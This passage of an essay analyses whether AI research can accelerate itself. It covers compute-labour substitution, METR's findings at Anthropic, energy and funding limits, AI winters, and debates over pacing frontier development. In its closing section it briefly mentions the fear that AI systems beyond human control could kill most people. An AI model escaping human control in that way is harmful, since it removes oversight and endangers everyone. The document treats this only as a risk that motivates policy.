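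Over longer periods, chips are unlike land because people can make more of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Better algorithms also let each chip do more. Between 2019 and 2026, they cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of about 700. By comparison, grain yields in Qing China rose by nearly a quarter in 127 years.

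Many of these gains came from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of each year's published methods and text collections. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. A shortage of data could therefore limit progress too. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers.

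### How well researchers can replace compute

If chips are fixed, the effect of extra AI researchers depends on how well their work can make up for a lack of experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute (*K*) and research labour (*L*) have equal weights, research output is

output = (0.5*K*^((σ − 1)/σ) + 0.5*L*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Suppose compute stays at 1 while research labour, human and AI combined, rises from 1 to 100. If the two substitute poorly, with σ at 0.5, the formula becomes

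1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/*L*) = 1 ÷ 0.505 ≈ 1.98

More labour shrinks only the second term, so output can never exceed 2. If they substitute well, with σ at 2, the result is

(0.5 + 0.5√*L*)² = 5.5² ≈ 30

The table gives research output for different amounts of labour. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to the square root of *K* × *L*.

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
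| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

With σ at 0.5 and labour at 100, doubling compute would raise output from 1.98 to 3.92, while doubling labour instead would barely change output. A boom could continue under these conditions, but only as fast as companies could add chips or learn more from each experiment.

### Estimates from AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, which measures how easily compute and labour substitute for each other, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If compute and labour substitute well, the companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee, and they did. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, meaning that a 1% rise in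 wages relative to the price of compute went with a 2.58% rise in compute per employee.

A different model of research reversed the result. It measures compute by the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI model. If a company has ten times as much compute as before, but its largest model also takes ten times as much to train, it can run no more of these experiments than before. Counted this way, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in this model of research, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

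Which model is right depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large ones. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small AI models, but other methods work at one size and not at another. AI researchers might find better ways to extrapolate, which would loosen the limit without new chips.

The data are too weak to settle the question, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. If the true ratio was constant, an incorrect assumption would not affect the results, but if it changed, the estimate based on full-size experiments could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments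 and only 10% to final training runs. The two figures may define research differently, but the gap between them shows that outsiders know little about how companies divide their compute.

Whether a boom can feed itself depends heavily on σ. If σ is above 1, the condition from the equation for ideas, λ + φ > 1, still applies. If σ is below 1 and the stock of chips is fixed, growth can accelerate only if φ alone is greater than 1. But if φ were greater than 1, even a constant number of human researchers would have produced accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

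### Why algorithmic progress still needs compute

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, thinks algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in AI capabilities, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on his essay *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 29,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

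Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in a single training run. But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Both can be true because a company may run thousands of experiments to find the method for one modest training run. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress, like TFP, as a remainder, in this case the improvement that training compute does not explain. That calculation leaves out the compute they used to find the better algorithm.

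Some algorithms also help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If better algorithms always needed larger runs, progress would eventually stop without more chips. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they expected to have more compute every year. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have reason to look for algorithms that don't need larger runs, as farmers in crowded Jiangnan looked for ways to save land.

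So far, compute does not seem to have prevented AI research from speeding up. In 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

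Outsiders cannot check the finding about bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) says the redacted evidence included the analysis of bottlenecks.

METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that faster researchers would have given Anthropic a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments as well. Allowing for this reduces AI's share to less than half. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to

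labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

To double progress with the same compute, Anthropic would have needed about 3.5 times as much labour. Alternatively, it could have doubled both. This model sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, at 1, so limited compute slows research but doesn't cap it.

An earlier calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that AI research could not yet sustain its own acceleration without more chips or people. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Each extra point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points since early 2025. Even if that is true, the gain per point is

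4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 0.09

or 9%. This is an average, and the latest points probably added more than the earlier ones.

### Memory, electricity and building sites

The stock of chips cannot grow 3.3-fold a year indefinitely. AI chips need large amounts of memory, which phones and other computers need too. If AI buyers already took half of the world's memory output, taking the rest would only double their supply, enough to sustain the recent rate of growth for about seven months. After that, AI companies would have to use memory more efficiently or wait for manufacturers to build more factories.

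Electricity is the closest modern equivalent of the fixed energy budget that Wrigley saw in pre-industrial economies, though the supply of electricity can grow. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity. If AI compute grew 3.3-fold a year and each unit needed 30% less electricity every year, total use would still grow 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, an industry that began with 1% of the world's electricity would need all of it in less than six years, so growth in compute would have to slow well before then.

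Companies also need places to build data centres. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Developers had cancelled projects worth $85 billion over three years. Such opposition delays construction and makes it more expensive, especially if the remaining sites are far from power stations and transmission lines. It does not cap the number of chips, because companies can build elsewhere.

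### Experiments that cannot be hurried

More chips do not remove every delay. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. At that pace, a company that had to finish each generation before starting the next could train at most four a year, however quickly its AI researchers worked. It could avoid some of the wait by training an existing model further, but nobody knows how much improvement that can bring.

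Outside computing, the delays can be much longer. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that adding artificial researchers speeds up the thinking in a project, but someone still has to run experiments and collect data. Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and half on experiments. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the project takes 50.5% as long, so research is 1.98 times as fast. The example with σ at 0.5 gave the same result for the same reason.

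COVID-19 vaccines show how experiments can limit the speed of research. In January 2020, scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health designed a vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it eleven months later. Most of that time went on tests, including a trial with about 30,000 volunteers, in which researchers had to wait for enough people to catch the disease. An AI system that designed the vaccine in a second would have saved only a few days.

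But the testing itself was much faster than usual. Governments paid for doses before the results were known, and developers overlapped stages of testing that they would normally have run one after another. So the length of a trial depends on money and rules as well as biology.

AI could also make each trial more productive. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If better predictions raised this to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, even if each trial took as long as before. *From AGI to ASI* calls it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands of artificial researchers would have a negligible effect on progress.

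### Weak links in the wider economy

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied a similar argument to whole economies in 2017. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises it, AI could replace people in producing ideas and in principle cause explosive growth, but the sectors hardest to improve would still limit the economy. Economists call such sectors or tasks weak links.

Charles Jones has since developed the argument further in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He observes that computers can invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth will not accelerate until machines can do the vast majority of these remaining tasks.

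A simple calculation shows why the last tasks matter so much. Suppose tasks substitute poorly, with σ at 0.5, and machines do the automated ones instantly. If people still do a share *h* of the tasks at their old speed, output rises to 1/*h* times its original level. Automating half the tasks doubles output, automating 90% raises it tenfold, and automating 99% raises it a hundredfold. By the same formula, unlimited free software would make the United States only about 2% richer, because software accounts for about 2% of its GDP:

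1 ÷ (1 − 0.02) ≈ 1.02

The calculation leaves out any people who move from automated tasks to the remaining ones, so it understates the gains.

In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), greater efficiency lets the same chips do more AI research, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Companies that keep adding copies of the same AI researcher may therefore be limited by those tasks, but a more capable AI researcher, with better judgement about research, could lift that limit.

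Jones accepts that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he expects modest effects on growth for a decade or two. His forecast draws on American economic history. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, find that the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of workers on the same kinds of tasks. Automation raises growth by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. It accounts for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that their paper projects that AI will raise output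 by about 4% by 2040 and that any explosion in growth will become detectable only after 2100.

These dates depend heavily on how quickly machines take over new tasks. Davidson and other economists built a model in which explosive growth is possible despite weak links if automation spreads fast enough. As Chan and colleagues note, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI did largely on its own, with people giving only broad direction, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Automation has usually spread through an economy far more slowly. But this was one AI company, where most of the work is digital and much of it is easy to check, so the rise is weak evidence of how fast automation will spread in hospitals or on building sites.

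### Cheap labour and the adoption of AI

Elvin's argument about cheap labour implies that employers will adopt AI slowly where wages are low and quickly in AI research, where salaries are very high. Adoption in AI research has been quick. For example, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

Adoption elsewhere has been slower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Cheap labour may be one reason, but firms also need time to reorganise their work, and early AI systems could not do many jobs reliably.

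Even where labour is cheap, the delay may be short if AI keeps getting cheaper. Suppose an AI system costs $30 a day and can replace a worker who earns $90 a day in one country and $10 in another. Employers who adopt it would save $60 a day in the richer country but lose $20 a day in the poorer one. If the system's cost halves every year, it will fall below $10 within two years. Until then, employers in the richer country would pay for the early, expensive versions, whereas if Elvin was right, nobody in China had reason to do the same for a cotton-spinning machine.

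Workers who lose their jobs to AI might accept lower wages elsewhere, which would delay automation of the remaining work. But wages would have to keep falling as fast as the price of AI to prevent that automation altogether. Low wages would delay it for longer if AI stopped getting cheaper, which might happen if demand for chips grew faster than supply.

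## Who pays for AI research

Companies can add chips only while somebody pays for them. Observatories from Baghdad to Istanbul closed after a ruler died or lost interest. AI researchers have lost much of their funding twice, in the 1970s and the late 1980s. They now have far more funders, but a few technology companies and investors still supply most of the money.

### Technology companies, investors and customers

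Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spend the most. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their spending on buildings and equipment at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They planned to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Amazon's share was about 30%, so the boom would weaken but not end if any one company stopped spending. Much of this money goes on data centres, which also run ordinary cloud services, so only part of it pays for AI research.

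The companies used to pay for most of this out of profits from advertising, shopping and cloud computing, but they are borrowing more. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total. That is about 8% of all bonds issued by financially strong companies, according to Bank of England estimates in Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank also estimates that these cloud companies' debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, writes that this includes leases, purchase contracts and guarantees, and is not a loss.

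AI companies also raise money by selling shares. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its first public sale on 19 November 2026, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares sold for $83 and ended the day at $97.17, which valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Investors bought the shares in a week when companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in market value.

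Unlike a sultan, these investors cannot stop paying halfway through. They can sell their shares to someone else, but Anthropic keeps the money. They also have little control over research. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and an independent trust chooses most of the directors. Investors' main power is to refuse to buy more shares later.

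*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic has nearly 2,000 customers that each pay at least $1 million a year. The five largest supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying ChatGPT users. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's plan.

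Governments now pay for a small share of AI research. American civilian agencies budgeted roughly $3 billion a year for it in the mid-2020s. The four technology companies spent more than that on buildings and equipment every two days in the third quarter of 2026.

### Circular financing

Some of the money returns to the companies that invested it. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on renting the cloud company's computers. The AI company also sells $4 billion of services to outside customers. Together the two companies report $14 billion of revenue, although outsiders have paid only $4 billion.

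The computers are real, and the investment may pay off if outside sales grow. If they do not, the cloud company loses both its investment and a large customer. Banks that lent it money because of the extra $10 billion of revenue are in trouble too. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another.

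Anthropic has close ties of this kind with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all invest in it, supply it with computing power and compete with it. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through online marketplaces that the three companies run. The customers on those marketplaces are mostly other businesses, so this revenue is not circular in the same way as the $10 billion in the example. But if the three companies turned against Anthropic, it could lose sales, computing power and investment together, so its position is the closest thing in today's AI industry to dependence on a patron.

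### The AI winters

Researchers call a long slump in funding an AI winter. *AI winter* dates the two main ones to 1974–80 and 1987–93.

The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes AI as one of the most controversial parts of computer science since the 1950s. Researchers had promised quick results to the few government agencies that AI relied on in the 1960s, above all the American defence research agency DARPA. In 1966 a committee of seven scientists gave the US government a very sceptical report on machine translation, and the government drastically cut funding for that work. In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey by the mathematician James Lighthill, who concluded that no part of the field had lived up to its promises. The British government then ended support for AI research at most universities. DARPA was disappointed with a speech-recognition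 project at Carnegie Mellon University and cancelled a grant of about $3 million a year.

Total funding for the field is hard to establish, but some groups lost nearly all their money. Work funded by other sources continued. The US National Institutes of Health supported medical programs such as Stanford's MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics, and IBM kept paying for research on speech recognition.

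The second winter followed a commercial boom. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Many ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, then the main programming language of AI. By 1987 ordinary workstations could run the same programs for less, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Manufacturers had sold perhaps 7,000 in total. Expert systems were also expensive to keep up to date.

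Government funding shrank at about the same time. The United States spent $1 billion on the Strategic Computing programme between 1983 and 1993 (Roland and Shiman, 2002), but from 1987 new managers at DARPA cut its AI research sharply.

The most important work of the period was on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI models. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised an efficient way to train them. AT&T's Bell Laboratories went on developing these networks through the winter, and by the late 1990s banks were using them to read millions of cheques a day.

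Both AI winters began mainly because the field had disappointed its funders, who still had money to spend on other things. The field had little income of its own. Even so, each slump lasted only about six years, and researchers could later continue work on ideas that others had published.

### What a bust would leave behind

Investors can lose heavily on a technology that stays in use. British railway shares lost well over half their value between 1845 and 1850, yet the network grew roughly fourfold in length during the 1840s and trains kept running on it. In the late 1990s, American telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. WorldCom, one of the largest, went bankrupt in 2002, but the cable later carried cheap internet traffic.

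Chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than railway cuttings or glass fibre. Suppose they last five years and a company has equal numbers of every age. If it stops buying, it loses a fifth of the original number each year and has none left after five years.

The stock of chips would be much younger if purchases stopped after a boom. The last column of the table shows the case in which purchases had grown 3.3-fold a year until they stopped, in line with recent growth in the world's stock of AI chips. About 70% of the computing power would be less than a year old when purchases stopped.

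| Years after purchases stop | Power left, evenly spread ages | Power left, after a boom |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 80% | 99% |
| 2 | 60% | 97% |
| 3 | 40% | 91% |
| 4 | 20% | 70% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

After a boom, researchers would keep more than 90% of their computing power for three years and then lose the rest within the next two. In practice the fall would be less abrupt, because owners can run old chips for longer if they can afford the electricity and repairs. Buildings and power connections would last for decades.

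The knowledge would outlast the chips. Anyone could still read the published methods, and people who had downloaded a model could keep using and changing it. Better methods could make up for some of the missing hardware. If the chips' ages were evenly spread, 40% of them would remain after three years, so methods that got 2.5 times as much out of each chip would restore the original capacity. Training methods improved by about that much every year between 2019 and 2026, but researchers had a growing supply of chips to test them on.

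Secret knowledge is less safe than published knowledge. The leading companies do not publish their best models or many of their methods. Some of these could be lost if a company failed and its staff scattered, though a buyer would probably preserve the most valuable ones.

### Can revenue pay for frontier research?

The main difference between AI research today and both court science and AI research before the earlier AI winters is that AI companies now have substantial sales. Ulugh Beg's astronomers had no customers to support them after his murder. If investors abandoned Anthropic, its customers would still be paying for most of what it does. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the third quarter of 2026, so sales covered about 97% of its costs, including research. This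 is a rapid improvement on 2025, for which *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion.

OpenAI depends much more on investors. Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, judging by a comparison with Anthropic in Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), a Chinese news analysis. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports a quarterly operating loss of $13.5 billion. Sales would then have covered

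10 ÷ (10 + 13.5) ≈ 0.43

or 43% of costs. OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. It had cut the target for its latest round of fundraising from $30 billion to $20 billion, and by 6 November it had raised only about $11 billion. But a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, it would last about three years.

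Even Anthropic is less secure than it looks from its sales, because it has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of this is due by the end of September 2027 and another $378 billion by the end of 2030. The first amount is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The second works out to about $116 billion a year, and revenue would have to rise by about 70% to cover those payments alone.

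A rise of 70% does not look difficult for a company whose sales grew 47% in a single quarter. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit before it sold its shares. But its income could fall while its costs stayed fixed, because many customers pay only for what they use and can leave at any time, while Anthropic owes minimum payments for computing whether or not it needs the capacity. Some customers may also be start-ups that depend on investors' money, so they would spend less if investment slumped.

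Competition also makes research harder to fund. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Downloadable models preserve knowledge in a bust, but they also limit what the leading companies can charge by giving customers a cheap alternative. In a crisis, a company could keep selling its existing models and save money by training fewer new ones, in which case research would shrink long before AI services disappeared.

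### A pause or a stall

A collapse in funding would probably be temporary if it began in the financial markets while research was still producing models worth their cost. If the failure of a large borrower scared lenders away from financing data centres, many investors would lose money. But customers would still want better models, and surviving companies could buy chips and buildings cheaply from bankrupt rivals. An interruption as long as an AI winter would be hard to see in most estimates of Song or Renaissance incomes.

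A loss of funding would count as a stall if investors left because better models were no longer profitable to develop. Suppose each new generation cost three times as much to develop as the last but raised revenue by only a tenth. Even with many idle chips for sale, investors would have no reason to return until someone found a cheaper way to make progress.

OpenAI's experience in the autumn looks a little like this, since GPT-6.2 did not increase its sales. But early testers disliked parts of the model, and Google's newest model was gaining market share within days of its release in late November, so at least some customers were still looking for something better.

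## Incumbents, governments and war as threats to AI research

Even with money available and better models to sell, AI research could stall if powerful companies kept out newcomers, if governments restricted the work, or if a war cut off the supply of chips. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey thinks the first two dangers are already visible in the United States and China.

### Frey's argument

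Frey (2025) argues in *How Progress Ends* that decentralised societies are better at finding new technologies and centralised ones at scaling up technologies that already work. Growth stops when institutions that suited one task cannot adapt to the other.

His usual example is a Soviet aircraft engineer with a new design. The engineer could ask the Red Army for money, and then perhaps two or three other bodies. If they all refused, the idea went no further. In 1999 the American investment firm Bessemer turned down Google, but other investors backed it. If each funder has a 10% chance of recognising a good idea, an engineer with four possible funders has a 34% chance of support, and one with forty has a 99% chance. The Soviet system did better at mass production, because officials could judge one factory by comparing it with others, but they had nothing to compare a new invention with.

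In Chicago Booth's podcast *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable*, Frey says that power is becoming more centralised in the two leading economies, China and the United States. Chinese provincial governors used to compete to meet growth targets and could experiment with policies. Since the 2010s Beijing has taken more control and relied more on state-owned companies. In the United States, large companies have gained market share, spent more on lobbying and sometimes bought promising rivals just to shut them down.

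Frey counts Song China among the leaders that lost their edge. In McKinsey's *What the history of progress and innovation tells us about disruption*, he says that most Song innovations helped the state, such as soil surveys that officials used to set taxes. But about half the iron in Hartwell's first estimate came from private works, and the period's many new farm tools helped farmers. Frey's other example, a unified writing system, dates from the third century BC, long before the Song.

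His account of later China is different. He says in Pethokoukis's interview *Why progress stops* that once China was unified and had fewer rivals, the state weakened, which let local elites and guilds set up monopolies. So he blames a strong bureaucracy for discouraging exploration and a weak one for failing to control the guilds. Both could be true, but a theory this flexible is hard to disprove.

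### What reviewers object to

Gardiner (2025) admires *How Progress Ends* but doubts that its terms are precise enough, or the data good enough, for a rigorous test. FEPS's review, *No guide for the future*, adds that Frey does not make clear where today's economies stand, or how anyone could tell when to switch from one system to the other. It also blames stagnation on private companies that have captured innovation, and regards public caution as a reasonable response to them.

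A review in the Claremont Review of Books objects that Frey trusts Soviet and Chinese growth figures, most of which came from the ruling parties. If much of that growth was fictitious, he has less evidence that centralised systems are good at scaling up. The hosts of the Chicago podcast think he underestimates China, because modern censors can block political material while letting scientific work through. Frey replied that China's main difficulty is attracting foreign researchers and keeping up international collaboration.

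He also underestimated AI. According to the Claremont review, the book relies on language models' near-zero scores up to 2024 on ARC, a test of unfamiliar puzzles. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version.

In the more recent *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), Frey points out that someone accountable for a result has to verify what an AI system produces. If an AI system drafts a document that would take a lawyer five hours to write, but the lawyer needs three hours to check it, the lawyer saves only two hours. Firms that hire fewer junior staff may later lack people who can do the checking. Checking takes almost no human time where a computer can do it, as Lean does for proofs, so it is a bigger obstacle in law and medicine than in mathematics or much of AI research.

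### Mokyr's four conditions

Mokyr lists four conditions for new useful knowledge. Able people need rewards for innovation and protection when they challenge accepted views. The market for ideas has to be competitive, with no dominant buyer or seller. Creative people must be free to move, and governments should be neither too controlling nor too absent. He thinks Europe increasingly met these conditions between 1450 and 1750.

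He is confident about the rewards today but fears that institutions will adapt too slowly. He notes that species can adapt to gradual change but that sudden shocks can cause mass extinctions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a similar worry. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a day to say hello.

### Competition among AI companies

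In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so established companies did not keep every newcomer out. Frey told the news outlet Science|Business that newcomers can still challenge established companies but that this is getting harder, and he treats OpenAI as an exception. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but Google did not launch a chatbot first, possibly because it feared losing search revenue.

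The three leaders are not fully independent, since Google owns a stake in Anthropic, and they have made similar bets. Frey worries that enthusiasm for large language models has drawn money away from other approaches. Some researchers are pursuing those approaches, including Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found a company in France.

Chinese companies also limit the leaders' control. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are Chinese and some months behind the best American ones. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on an index that Sebastian Raschka describes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). If all three American leaders closed, others with enough chips could restart from only months behind.

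### Can researchers still move?

Employees can move easily between American companies. California does not enforce contracts that bar them from joining a competitor, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Frey believes that all the inventors of the transformer have left Google.

Moving between countries has become harder. In September 2025 the US government announced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire foreign engineers. Mokyr warns that scientists will go elsewhere if countries become less welcoming. Frey thinks China is unlikely to attract many of them, and much of its research comes from people who studied abroad or work with foreigners.

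Galileo needed only a foreign printer to publish his banned book, but a researcher who leaves a leading AI company needs another employer with a very large data centre, and few countries have one. Downloaded models, however, cross borders more easily than books did, and no government can recall every copy.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

A slowdown caused by safety limits on AI research is not a stall if researchers, equipment and knowledge stay in place, because work can speed up again when the limits end.

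On 28 July 2026, staff at AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures that day, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", because they were worried about competitive pressure as AI sped up AI research. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they were asking for the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

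Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains the problem with a standard example from game theory. The table shows invented payoffs to one company.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, the company gains one point by racing. But if both race, each gets 1 point, whereas each would get 3 if neither raced. A fine of 2 points would make racing unprofitable if inspectors caught every offender. If they caught only one in four, the expected fine would be 0.5 points, and the company would still gain by racing. A limit on AI research therefore depends on reliable monitoring.

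### Amodei's proposals and the bills in Congress

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and allow evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his principles a company that built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next.

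If a generation of models normally took six months, a 90-day wait after each one would cut the number of generations a year from two to about 1.3. If AI researchers shortened the normal time to one month, the same wait would cut the number from twelve to three. A fixed wait has the largest effect when research is fastest, which is when supervisors would have the most trouble keeping up.

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in Transformer, compares. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion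 draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and this delay illustrates Mokyr's fear because AI took over about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in only five months.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, criticized Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already asked whether the industry should police itself, since Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

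In October Sacks criticised an earlier bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and Sacks argued that this would eventually include most of Silicon Valley. Training costs partly support his argument. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second needs about 7 million hours to reach 10²⁵. At $2 an hour, the training would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the cost will fall as chips improve.

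Fixed compliance costs also favour large companies. A cost of $10 million a year would take a fifth of the revenue of a start-up with annual sales of $50 million, but less than 0.02% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. Frey similarly says that Europe's data protection law hurt small firms more than large ones. A mandatory wait would instead mainly hold back whichever company was ahead. Regulatory capture is therefore a stronger objection to paperwork and low thresholds than to the wait.

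### The case for and against pacing

Supporters of pacing argue that a delay is easier to reverse than a catastrophe. Some researchers fear that AI systems beyond human control could kill most or all people. Even a much smaller disaster could lead to harsher and longer restrictions than a planned slowdown would.

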